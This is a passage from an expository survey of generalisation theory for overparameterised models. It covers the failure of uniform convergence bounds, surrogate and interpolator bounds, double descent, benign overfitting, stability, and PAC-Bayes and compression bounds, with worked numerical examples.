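| From the training set, with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

A training example gets the extra 32 because its own noise vector is part of w₂. A new noise vector is almost perpendicular to w₂ when D is much larger than n. With 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, the standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier fits the whole training set and makes about 4 mistakes per 100,000 new examples.

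The last row of the table describes the *bad dataset*, which is the training set with the sign of every noise vector reversed and the signals and labels unchanged. The classifier gets every example in it wrong. Yet the bad dataset is exactly as probable as the original, because the noise follows a bell curve centred on zero, which is symmetric.

No choice of collection can exclude the bad datasets. If δ is 1/4, the training sets outside the collection have total probability at most 1/4. By symmetry, so do the training sets whose bad counterparts are outside it. So with probability at least 1/2, a training set and its bad counterpart are both in the collection. For nearly all of these training sets, the classifier has a tiny test error ε but an error of 100% on the bad dataset. The bound has to cover this classifier on this dataset, so it is at least 1 − ε, which is more than 99.9% in the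 example.

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem thus concerns a class that already excludes every poor classifier. It also shows how norms can grow with the data. The weight vector here has length about 6 sqrt(n), because each new example adds its own noise. When the weights and inputs are rescaled to length 1, the margin shrinks as 1/sqrt(n), which cancels the benefit of more data in the margin bound for support vector machines. The main term of that bound therefore stays at about 380 percentage points for any n.

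Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in an experiment with a neural network. The data lay on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the task was to tell which sphere a point came from. A two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units learned to do this well from between about 4,000 and 65,000 examples. They made the bad dataset by moving each training point straight across to the other sphere and switching its label. The network misclassified all of these points, even though they follow the same distribution as the training data. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny distortions around the training points.

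### The limits of the construction

On a bad dataset, the classifier's error is far above its test error. This gap is harmless to an engineer, who worries only about a model that does worse on new data than in training. A one-sided bound, which limits only how far test error can exceed training error, doesn't fail in the construction. All the remaining functions have a test error of at most ε, so their test error can't exceed their training error by more than ε. But this doesn't explain why the test error is low, because the argument assumes that it is.

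Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to purely one-sided bounds, but answer that existing techniques all give two-sided ones. They also show that PAC-Bayesian bounds, which cover an average over many networks and usually take a one-sided form, become nearly vacuous in these examples too.

Two other exclusions appear in both the original paper and Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021). The results do not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. They also do not contradict the equivalence between uniform convergence and learnability, because learnability requires success on every distribution, and the construction uses only one.

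Some later accounts overstate the result. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) says Nagarajan and Kolter proved that any uniform bound over a fixed class must be vacuous in deep learning, because such classes contain models that memorise noise. They proved that such bounds fail in particular examples, and the class in their linear example contains no models with high test error.

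### Applying the bound to a nearby model

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the direct approach fails, and prove that it also fails in linear regression with more dimensions than examples. Their remedy is to apply uniform convergence to a *surrogate*, a second model that behaves much like the learned one. The gap of the learned model is the sum of three terms:

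- the learned model's test error minus the surrogate's test error;
- the surrogate's own generalisation gap;
- the surrogate's training error minus the learned model's training error.

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle term. A good surrogate fits the training data slightly less well than the learned model does, but depends much less on the details of that data.

One of their examples is a simpler variant of the Nagarajan–Kolter construction. Each input has 40 bits, and its label depends on whether more than half of them are ones. The learner is wrong only on mirror images of its training examples (the same inputs with every bit flipped) that are not themselves in the training set. With 50,000 examples, its test error is at most about 5 in 100 million. But the mirror image of the whole training set is a bad dataset, which pushes any uniform bound above 99.8%.

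Negrea and colleagues build the surrogate by discarding the first k bits of every training example and averaging over all the classifiers the learner could have produced with other values for those bits. On average this leaves the test error unchanged, and it raises the training error very little. The surrogate does well on the mirror images because few of the averaged classifiers have stored exactly the discarded bits. If k is 30, their formula bounds the learner's expected gap at about 0.02%.

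In the regression example, the surrogate is the model that the same procedure would have fitted to labels without noise. Nobody could compute it in practice, but it only has to exist for the proof. They conclude that the test error approaches the noise level, which is the lowest possible value, under the conditions that Bartlett and others had already found for benign overfitting, where a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well. (They had first claimed slightly weaker conditions, and withdrew that claim after Alexander Tsigler pointed out an error.)

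This is a weaker defence of uniform convergence than the paper's title suggests. Nagarajan and Kolter had already noted that one could set w₂ to zero in their example and easily bound the simple classifier that remains, but they held that this would not fully explain why the original classifier works. Negrea and colleagues agree that uniform convergence then supplies only part of the explanation, because one still has to show by other means that the two models have similar test errors. They also warn that a careless choice of surrogate makes the argument circular. A surrogate that averages over all possible training sets has no gap on average, so the sum of three terms only restates the question.

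### Covering only the models that fit the data

In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) leave the learned model unchanged but restrict the bound to weight vectors that fit the training data exactly and have length at most B. They study linear regression with Gaussian inputs, noise of variance σ² and at least as many dimensions as examples. The classical bound for functions with no training errors relies on a similar restriction, and in 2020 Lijia Zhou and colleagues proposed using one for noisy data.

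The restriction removes the problem of bad datasets. A model that gets a bad dataset completely wrong does not fit that dataset, so the bound no longer has to cover the pair. For the models it does cover, Koehler and colleagues prove that with high probability

test error ≤ (1 + a small term) × B²T/n

where T is the average squared length of an input. They also show that under suitable conditions the shortest weight vector that fits the data has length at most about ‖w*‖ + σ sqrt(n/T), where w* is the true weight vector. Putting this length in place of B gives

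test error ≤ about (σ + ‖w*‖ sqrt(T/n))²

When ‖w*‖² T is small compared with n, the right-hand side is close to σ², and no model can do better than that. The conditions require the inputs to have far more low-variance directions than there are examples. The fitted model can then spread the memorised noise so thinly over these directions that it hardly affects new predictions.

The constant in a bound matters more here than it usually does in learning theory. A model that fits noisy data exactly has a training error of zero and a test error of at least σ², so no valid bound on its gap can fall below σ², however much data there is. Such a bound can still be informative, although Sterkenburg and colleagues infer that it must be vacuous. A bound of 1.01σ², for example, would be only 1% above the lowest possible test error. But a bound of 2σ² would be twice the true error, and more data would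 not fix this.

 

Earlier work implied a bound of the same form, but with a large constant and logarithmic factors. Koehler and colleagues removed both for Gaussian data.

Koehler and colleagues' bound also covers every short weight vector that fits the data, not only the shortest. A vector 10% longer than the shortest has an error at most about 21% higher. This is evidence that low norm itself explains the good predictions, which an analysis of the shortest solution alone could not show. But the proof relies on Gaussian inputs, and they leave the extension to deep networks open.

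### Bounds for one trained network

Recent work is similarly divided. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) still offers a uniform convergence bound, whose main term can be computed from the path the weights take during training. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) dismisses uniform convergence bounds as vacuous at practical scale.

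Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, take a middle course. Their bound holds for all settings of the weights at once, but each setting has its own complexity. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

gap ≤ sqrt((1/n) Σ (width of layer + width of the layer before) × effective dimension)

where the sum runs over the layers. The effective dimension is roughly the number of directions that the training data occupy as they enter a layer. In their experiments it often fell as networks grew, and most layers of one network trained on CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension near zero. However, the version that they prove without extra assumptions depends on the unknown data distribution. The version that uses only the training set needs a further condition, and they describe verifying it as an open problem.

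In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the noise vectors point in almost as many perpendicular directions as there are examples, so the effective dimension is large and this formula gives a bound far above 100%. If the bound succeeds on real networks, it will be because their layers compress real data, a kind of compression the linear example does not allow.

Nagarajan and Kolter suggested algorithmic stability as an alternative to uniform convergence, but it also has limits. In *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, Katende (2026) sketches a proof that in some cases of benign overfitting, replacing one training example changes the fitted model too much for his type of stability bound to be small.

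### Failure in principle or failure of a form

Guarantees that ignore the data distribution fail in principle for networks that can memorise their training sets. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this does not refute any theorem, since a learner can succeed on a particular distribution without a guarantee that covers every distribution.

The difficulty also extends beyond uniform convergence. According to *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), when models are overparameterised, any bound that ignores the training algorithm is far from tight for a large fraction of algorithm-distribution pairs. Even a bound that accounts for the algorithm cannot be tight for every distribution if the algorithm learns sufficiently well, so a tight bound needs assumptions about both the algorithm and the distribution.

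Two-sided bounds over a fixed class provably fail in the constructed examples and are conjectured to fail for networks trained on real images. The surrogate argument and the restriction to models that fit the data show that other forms of uniform convergence can succeed, even with noisy labels, but so far the sharp results cover only linear regression and artificial problems. Each of these results also requires a separate fact about the learned model, such as that it has a small norm or is close to a simpler model. For deep networks, establishing such a fact would require an account of which solutions gradient descent selects.

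## The view that training selects well among perfect fits

Many settings of the weights fit a training set perfectly but give different predictions on new inputs, and gradient descent stops at only one of them. Some theorists conclude that the size of the hypothesis class hardly matters, because the training algorithm picks a particular member of it. They then have to explain which member it picks and why that one predicts well. Experiments that replace gradient descent with random search raise doubts about how much the algorithm contributes. The best evidence for the algorithm's role comes from linear models, where one can work out the selected solution exactly.

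### Two unknowns and one equation

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has the input (1, 2) and the label 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit this example perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). These solutions form a line, and the data provide no basis for choosing among them.

Gradient descent still converges to one particular solution. The gradient of half the squared error is (prediction − label) × (1, 2), so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75). The error halves at each step, and the weights converge to (1, 2). This path meets the line of solutions at a right angle, so (1, 2) is the solution nearest to the starting point. Because the starting point was zero, it is also the solution with the smallest norm, or length.

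The argument works for any number of weights and examples. Each gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero never leave the space those inputs span, and that space contains only one perfect fit. If the rows of a matrix X are the training inputs (none of them a combination of the others) and y is the list of labels, the *minimum-norm solution* is

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

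A different start or algorithm can lead to a different solution. Gradient descent from (2, −1) ends at (3, 1). A greedy method that starts at zero and changes only the weight with the steepest slope ends at (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute weights. For the new input (2, −1), the solutions (1, 2), (3, 1) and (0, 2.5) predict 0, 5 and −2.5. The minimum-norm solution, (1, 2), predicts 0 because this input is perpendicular to everything in the training data. That prediction is good only if directions missing from the data don't affect the output.

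### The U-shaped curve and the second descent

Statisticians had a good reason to distrust perfect fits. Imagine fitting the same type of model to many independent training sets and recording its prediction at one input. The *bias* is the difference between the average prediction and the true value, and the *variance* measures how much the predictions scatter around their average. If the labels contain noise of variance σ², then

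expected squared error = bias² + variance + σ²

In the textbook account of the *bias-variance trade-off*, larger models have less bias and more variance. Test error therefore follows a U-shaped curve as the model grows, and the statistician should choose the size at the bottom of the curve.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the U-shaped curve of test error past the size at which models fit their training data exactly. One experiment used 10,000 MNIST digits and a two-layer network whose first layer had fixed random weights, so training adjusted only the N second-layer weights for each output. Where many solutions fitted the data, they took the one with the smallest norm. As N grew, test error fell, rose to a sharp peak at N = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability, and then fell below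 its earlier minimum. They called this pattern *double descent*. The limiting model, with infinitely many features, performed best.

They found a similar curve for a two-layer network with every weight trained, using 4,000 images of digits. The peak came at about 40,000 weights, because the network has to match ten output values for each image. With 784 pixels per image, a network of that size has only about 50 hidden units.

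At the peak, barely one solution fits the training data exactly, so the algorithm has no others to choose from. It has to match the noise with whatever features are available, including ones that hardly occur in the data, and this requires very large weights. Adding features makes more solutions available, and the smallest norm among them falls. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, that norm fell from about 695 with 40 random features to about 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve looked smoother.

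A simple case has exact formulas. Let each input consist of p independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and fit n examples by least squares, taking the minimum-norm solution when p exceeds n. On average, noise in the labels adds σ²p/(n − p − 1) to the test error when p is below n − 1, and σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1. The minimum-norm solution also misses a share 1 − n/p of the signal (measured by squared length), because it is zero in directions the data do not cover. For 100 examples:

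| Weights | Error added by noise | Share of signal lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02σ² | 0% |
| 90 | 10σ² | 0% |
| 110 | 11.1σ² | 9% |
| 200 | 1.01σ² | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11σ² | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.01σ² | 99% |

More data can make a model worse under the same formulas. With 110 weights, increasing the number of examples from 50 to 100 raises the error due to noise from 0.85σ² to 11.1σ².

Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues reported both effects for deep networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2020), where they varied network size, training length and the number of examples. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) restates their hypothesis. They define the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. When this number is far below or far above n, they expect added complexity to reduce test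 error. When it is close to n, added complexity may help or hurt. Longer training also raises the effective complexity, so test error can fall, rise and fall again within a single run.

### Precursors and limits of double descent

Belkin and colleagues suggested that statisticians had missed the second descent because they usually worked with a small, fixed set of features or used regularisation, which flattens the peak. But *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues found it in minimum-norm linear classifiers as they varied the number of examples. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved that, in particular settings, such a classifier improves as soon as the ratio of examples to weights moves away from one. By 2000 Robert Duin had published curves from real data that closely resemble Belkin's, and he and Marina Skurichina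 had shown that adding random features could improve a classifier at the peak. Support vector machines showed no peak in these early studies, so the shape depends on how the algorithm chooses a solution as well as on the number of weights.

None of this requires a deep network. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) shows the same curve for a linear model with random features, and gets a degree-150 polynomial to fit sensibly by penalising its higher-order terms more heavily.

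Double descent may also matter little in practice. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it is no longer expected under early stopping (ending training before the model fits the noise) and stochastic gradient descent, and it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. The peak is also hard to locate. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network would need about a billion weights to fit ImageNet exactly, one for each pairing of an image with a category. But the Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels with far fewer weights.

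### Hiding noise in unimportant directions

In the table above, the noise becomes harmless only as the signal disappears. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a minimum-norm solution can keep the signal and still fit the noise harmlessly, which they call *benign overfitting*. The answer depends on how the variance of the inputs is distributed over different directions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal directions, from largest to smallest. They define two *effective ranks* for the directions that remain after the first k:

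r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

Both are soft counts of the remaining directions. If p directions remain with equal variance, both equal p, and if a few dominate, both are small. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. The theorem says that, up to constant factors, the noise adds

σ² (k\*/n + n/R_{k\*})

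to the test error, as long as k\* is less than a certain fraction of n. If it is larger, the damage is at least a constant times σ². The loss of signal is small if r_0 is small compared with n. In words, a perfect fit to noisy data is nearly optimal when a few high-variance directions carry the signal, and the number of low-variance directions far exceeds the number of examples.

For 1,000 examples whose inputs have variance 1 in ten directions and variance 0.00001 in a million others, r_0 is 20, k\* is 10 and R_10 is a million. The noise therefore adds roughly 0.01σ² + 0.001σ². The first term is the usual error in estimating ten weights from 1,000 examples.

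The second term comes from memorising the noise. Within the million small directions, each input has a squared length of about 10, while the inner product of two different inputs is typically about 0.01. The model can therefore fit the noise e in one label by using the part of that input in the small directions, which shifts the prediction for a new input by only about 0.01 × e/10, or 0.001e. The shifts from 1,000 examples have random signs, so their total variance is 1,000 × 0.001² × σ² = 0.001σ². The noise in Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier has little effect on new predictions for the same reason.

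For a fixed distribution in infinitely many dimensions, benign overfitting requires a very specific pattern of variances. A kth variance proportional to 1/(k ln²(k + 1)) allows it, but one proportional to 1/k^α does not for any α above 1. The conditions are much less strict when the number of dimensions is finite and grows faster than the number of examples. Adding a small, equal variance in every direction is then often sufficient.

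One cannot always detect benign overfitting from the fitted model either. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) considers a broad type of error bound based on the fitted model, and proves that any such bound that is valid for enough distributions must be too large by a constant for some fairly ordinary distribution.

### Wide networks and the harm done by noise

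Very wide networks provide a link from linear models to deep learning. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, explains that under a standard scaling, gradient descent can fit the data while each weight barely moves from its random starting value w₀. The network is then close to its linear approximation

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + (w − w₀) · ∇f(x; w₀)

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. This is a linear model with a fixed set of features, the entries of the gradient. Among the perfect fits, gradient descent selects the one closest to w₀, just as in the example with two weights. What the model learns depends on its *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their gradients. A kernel has *eigenfunctions*, which are basic patterns over the inputs, each with an eigenvalue. Gradient descent fits the patterns with the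 largest eigenvalues first, and for these networks they tend to be smooth.

Even here, the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues does not apply directly, because it assumes that inputs are built from independent components. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) analysed kernel methods using approximations from statistical physics, which their experiments supported. They kept the input distribution fixed and let the number of examples grow. Overfitting is *benign* if the test error approaches σ², *tempered* if it settles at a higher finite level, and *catastrophic* if it grows without limit. For classifiers, catastrophic overfitting means doing no better than guessing. When the kernel's eigenvalues fall off as 1/i^α with α above 1, the test error approaches ασ².

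| Method | Limiting test error |
|---|---|
| Kernel regression with a fixed penalty on the norm | σ² |
| Laplace kernel or ReLU NTK in d dimensions, fitted exactly | (1 + 1/d)σ² |
| Copying the label of the nearest training example | 2σ² |
| Gaussian kernel, fitted exactly | infinite |

For a ReLU NTK in ten dimensions, then, fitting the noise raises the error by about 10% however much data there is. All the kernel methods in the table choose a minimum-norm solution or a penalised version of it. So low norm alone doesn't guarantee good predictions, because the result depends on which norm the kernel defines.

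Mallinar and colleagues also trained deep networks to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping a share of the training labels. Networks that fitted every label made more mistakes as the share grew, and larger training sets did not remove these extra mistakes. When they stopped training early on a task with two digits, test error approached zero as the data grew, despite the flipped labels. Networks thus seem to learn the pattern first, and fitting the noise afterwards does moderate harm. The datasets were moderate in size, but these results count against the claim that perfect fits are harmless in deep learning.

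### Predicting at new inputs

Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, argues that double descent seems to contradict statistics partly because classical statisticians often evaluated a model at its training inputs, with fresh noise in the labels, while machine learning researchers evaluate it at new inputs. The classical evaluation is like repeating a trial with the same doses.

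The difference matters even for a method that averages the labels of the nearest training examples. Suppose the true value equals the input and there are two training examples, at 0 and 1, each with label noise of variance σ².

| Input | Examples averaged | Size of bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (in the training set) | 1 | 0 | σ² |
| 0 (in the training set) | 2 | 0.5 | σ²/2 |
| 0.4 (new) | 1 | 0.4 | σ² |
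| 0.4 (new) | 2 | 0.1 | σ²/2 |

Averaging reduces variance but adds bias at the training input, whereas it reduces both at the new input. Curth found the same in a simulation with 100 examples and five input variables. At new inputs, both bias and variance fell as the number of neighbours averaged increased to about ten. Even without noise, test error at these inputs was still U-shaped, because of bias alone.

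A second descent is impossible when error is measured at the training inputs. A model that fits the data exactly predicts the noisy training label at each of those inputs, so its expected squared error against a fresh label is 2σ², however large the model is. Its error at new inputs can differ, because the model can match the noise with a narrow spike at each training point and be smooth everywhere else.

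In earlier work, Curth, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar replotted Belkin's examples with linear regression, trees and boosting against the *effective number of parameters*, which measures how much flexibility a model uses in its predictions. Measured at new inputs, this number falls as parameters are added beyond the peak in test error, so the double-descent curve becomes a U when plotted against it. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) reports a similar pattern for networks on CIFAR-10, where bigger networks did not necessarily learn more complex functions for unseen images. On this evidence, the raw parameter count is a poor measure of complexity, and the bias-variance trade-off may still hold. But a second fall in test error does not prove that variance is falling. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that bias can shrink faster than variance grows, so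 the two have to be measured separately.

Curth's argument explains textbook intuitions better than it explains learning theory, because Vapnik and Chervonenkis's guarantees were always about fresh inputs, as were the early studies that found the peak. The argument does matter in practice when training inputs recur. If a hospital records age only as "under 60" or "60 and over", many new patients will match old records exactly, and a model that has memorised noisy outcomes will repeat them in its predictions.

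### A guarantee about the algorithm

*Algorithmic stability* offers a way to bound the gap without identifying the selected solution. Suppose that replacing any one training example changes the trained model's loss on any input by at most β. Take a training example z, replace it with a fresh one and retrain. The new model has never seen z, so its expected loss on z equals the expected test error. The old model's loss on z is part of the training error. The two models differ by only one training example, so these losses differ by at most β. Averaging over all the training examples gives

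expected generalisation gap ≤ β

For example, suppose an algorithm predicts the average of n labels that all lie between 0 and 1. Replacing one label moves the average by at most 1/n and any squared error by at most 2/n, so the expected gap is at most 2/n. The proof does not depend on the rest of the class, so adding a million erratic functions that the algorithm would never return would not change the bound.

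For a network, one can follow the effect of the replaced example through training. Katende assumes that each step multiplies the existing difference between two runs by at most a and adds at most b. If b is 0.001, the difference stays below 0.01 when a is 0.9. After 1,000 steps, it can reach 1 when a is 1, and more than 2,000 when a is 1.01. The guarantee is therefore useful only if training shrinks small differences or hardly magnifies them.

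Stability has the same limitation as uniform convergence when a regression model fits noisy labels exactly. The gap between test and training error is then at least σ², so β must also be at least σ², even when the model's predictions are nearly optimal.

### Networks that learn features

In the linear and fixed-kernel results, the features are fixed before training, and training only changes how they are combined. Practical networks also learn their features. For example, an image classifier may develop units that respond to edges, textures and then whole objects. The fixed-kernel theory leaves out feature learning and any benefit that depends on it. Favero notes that under this theory, depth gives fully connected networks no advantage.

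A different scaling of the output makes the weights move a long way during training, and the features adapt to the data. The training dynamics are then no longer linear, and the simple rule that gradient descent ends at the nearest solution no longer applies. Favero reports that most progress on this case concerns two-layer networks, and that the generalisation of these networks remains difficult to analyse.

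In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Elon Litman and Gabe Guo try to cover such networks by letting the kernel change during training. At each moment, the kernel determines which combinations of the training outputs a small step can alter. Adding up these effects over the run divides the combinations into a *signal channel*, through which training reduced the loss, and a *reservoir*, which training never altered. They prove that error left in the reservoir cannot affect any test prediction, because it never changed the weights.

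This result is exact, but it is less informative about perfect fits than it may seem. A network trained with squared loss until it matches every noisy label has no training error left, so all of the noise has passed through the signal channel and none remains in the reservoir.

Their second argument deals with noise in that channel. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. Where there is a real pattern, the gradients from different batches agree on average, and their effects add up in proportion to training time T. The effect of random differences between batches grows only as the square root of T. Noise in the training set as a whole still exerts a steady push, and they bound its effect by a multiple of T/sqrt(n). However, this bound assumes that replacing two training examples changes the relevant part of the gradient by only about 1/n, which is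 itself a stability condition that they do not derive for real networks.

Under a third theorem, for squared loss, a linear rule converts the changes in the training outputs exactly into the changes in the test outputs. In an experiment where the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, the rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the true changes and a relative error of 16.5%. But computing the rule requires the network's gradients at the test inputs throughout training. The rule describes how a network reached its predictions and does not explain in advance why they should be good.

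Litman and Guo also tested a training method based on the theory. It updates a weight only if the square of its average gradient over a batch of b examples exceeds the variance of its gradient across those examples divided by b − 1. With 65 examples, the size of the average has to be more than an eighth of the standard deviation. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a task on which networks often fit the training set long before they do well on new examples. The method reached 95% accuracy on new examples after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for AdamW, a standard optimiser. It also raised accuracy from 56.6% to 64.1% when they fine-tuned a language model on data about which of two answers is better, with 30% of the preferences reversed. These results support the idea that agreement between examples separates signal from noise. They are weaker evidence about why ordinary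 training works, since ordinary training doesn't apply this filter.

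## The view that older prior-weighted bounds already suffice

In a 2025 position paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, Wilson argued that the failure of uniform guarantees does not call for a new theory. Understanding deep learning, he wrote, "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity give no useful guarantee for a network that can fit noise, but points out that they are only two of the classical tools. Other bounds, also decades old, assign a prior probability to each function. Their guarantee for a trained network depends on that network's own prior probability and not on what the rest of the class could fit.

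### Unequal shares in the union bound

The proof for a finite class starts from a total risk of failure, δ, and in effect gives every function an equal share of it, δ/|H|. The union bound works just as well with unequal shares. Before seeing any data, the engineer fixes a prior P that gives each function h a probability P(h), with the probabilities summing to at most one. She then allows h a risk of P(h)δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the gap ε that goes with this risk satisfies

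exp(−2nε²) = P(h)δ

The risks still add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

gap ≤ sqrt((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

This bound, the *countable-hypothesis bound*, differs from the finite-class bound only in having ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln|H|. The size of the class no longer appears, so the class can even be infinite, provided its functions can be listed. If all the functions are equally probable, P(h) is 1/|H| and the two bounds are the same.

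A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not false. Wilson stresses that the prior need not match the process that produced the data, or even the preferences of the training algorithm. It only has to be chosen independently of the training data.

A convenient prior uses a compression format fixed in advance and assigns a probability of about 2^−b to a function whose compressed file has b bits. Then ln(1/P(h)) is about b ln 2, plus a small term for marking where the file ends. In theory, the ideal file size is the function's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can calculate this in general, but the bound needs only an upper limit, which any actual file provides.

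Suppose the engineer compresses her million-weight network from 32 million bits to 16,000, or 2 kilobytes. With 50,000 images and δ at 5%, the bound on the gap falls from about 15 to about 0.33.

Writing out one of ten categories for each of the 50,000 images takes about 166,000 bits. Random labels almost never have a much shorter description, so a network that fits them all cannot be compressed much below that size, and the bound is vacuous. Real labels follow a pattern, so a network that fits them may compress to a much smaller size. The same architecture can therefore have a vacuous bound on random labels and a useful one on real labels. The bounds that Zhang and colleagues' experiment ruled out could not differ between the two cases.

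### A bound for a cloud of networks

*PAC-Bayes bounds* apply the same idea to a probability distribution over networks. The engineer fixes a prior P over the weights, trains on the data, and then chooses any distribution Q she likes. In the version that David McAllester introduced in 1999, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average test error ≤ average training error + sqrt((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

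where both averages are over networks drawn from Q. The *KL divergence*, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) for weights w drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on weights that were improbable under P.

For example, let P treat all 2^32,000,000 settings of the million weights as equally likely, and let Q be spread evenly over a fraction 2^−16,000 of them. The KL divergence is then 16,000 ln 2, and the penalty is again about 0.33. Specifying any one of these settings under P would take 32 million bits. But if every setting in the fraction will do, the engineer doesn't need to specify which one she means, and the penalty leaves out the bits needed to choose among them. At the other extreme, if Q picks a single function h with certainty, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) and the result is almost the same as the countable-hypothesis bound.

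If the prior and posterior are both independent Gaussians over the weights, the KL divergence is a sum with one term for each weight. A weight that barely affects the predictions can keep its prior distribution and adds nothing. A weight whose posterior mean has to be one prior standard deviation from the prior mean, with a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, adds 2.3 nats, or about 3.3 bits. So the bound, unlike BIC, has no fixed penalty per weight.

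### Preferences instead of prohibitions

Under bounds of this kind, a very large function class does no harm as long as the prior strongly favours some functions over others. Wilson calls such a preference a *soft inductive bias* and contrasts it with restrictions that remove functions from the class. A convolutional network, for example, is restricted to applying the same small set of weights at every position in an image. A soft version would keep all the weights of a fully connected network but penalise departures from this pattern.

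His main illustration is the penalised polynomial from the previous section, f(x) = Σ w_j x^j, fitted by minimising

misfit to the data + Σ γ^j w_j²

with γ greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty when it multiplies x, but 1,024 when it multiplies x^10. The polynomial therefore fits data from a simple curve mainly with its low-order terms. Pure noise needs the high-order terms as well, and the polynomial uses them, because Wilson gives the misfit far more weight than the penalty. At order 150, it fits noise exactly. He also compared three smaller polynomials, of order 2, of order 15 without the penalty and of order 15 with it, on three problems of differing complexity. The penalised one did as well as or better than the others at every size of training set.

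This directly challenges the reasoning behind BIC, which Schwarz illustrated with the choice of a polynomial's degree. Wilson discusses a later example from a textbook by Christopher Bishop, in which a Bayesian score picks a polynomial of intermediate degree. He attributes the result to a prior that treats all the coefficients alike. With a prior that shrinks the coefficients of higher-order terms more, the score could favour a polynomial of any degree, however high.

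Wilson makes the same point about noisy labels with a *Gaussian process*, a prior over functions instead of weights. The function's values at any set of inputs jointly follow a bell curve, and a kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. Following earlier work with Pavel Izmailov, he fitted a Gaussian process to CIFAR-10 with a growing share of altered labels. It matched every training label, and its accuracy on new images was reasonable but declined steadily as the share grew, as Zhang and colleagues had found for networks. The *marginal likelihood*, the probability that the prior gives to the training labels, also fell. It corresponds directly to a PAC-Bayes bound, so the guarantee weakens as the labels get noisier.

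The Gaussian process is good evidence that a model other than a deep network can fit noise and still predict well, but it is weaker evidence about why deep networks can. Somebody chose the polynomial's penalty and the Gaussian process's kernel, whereas an ordinary network trained without regularisation has no explicit preference for simple functions.

### Bounds for image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples, in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Around each trained network they placed a Gaussian distribution over the weights, and adjusted its centre and its spread in every direction to make a PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random starting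 weights, which is valid because those weights are chosen without using the training data.

For a network with 471,000 weights, the KL divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, and the bound on the test error was 16.1%. Across six networks with up to 2.4 million weights, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. With random labels, the divergence was 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous.

These bounds apply to a randomised network that draws fresh weights from the bell curve for every prediction, not to the networks that gradient descent produced. The randomised network's test error was about 3.2% to 3.5%, so the bounds were roughly five to six times the actual error. The original networks had test errors of 1.3% to 1.8%.

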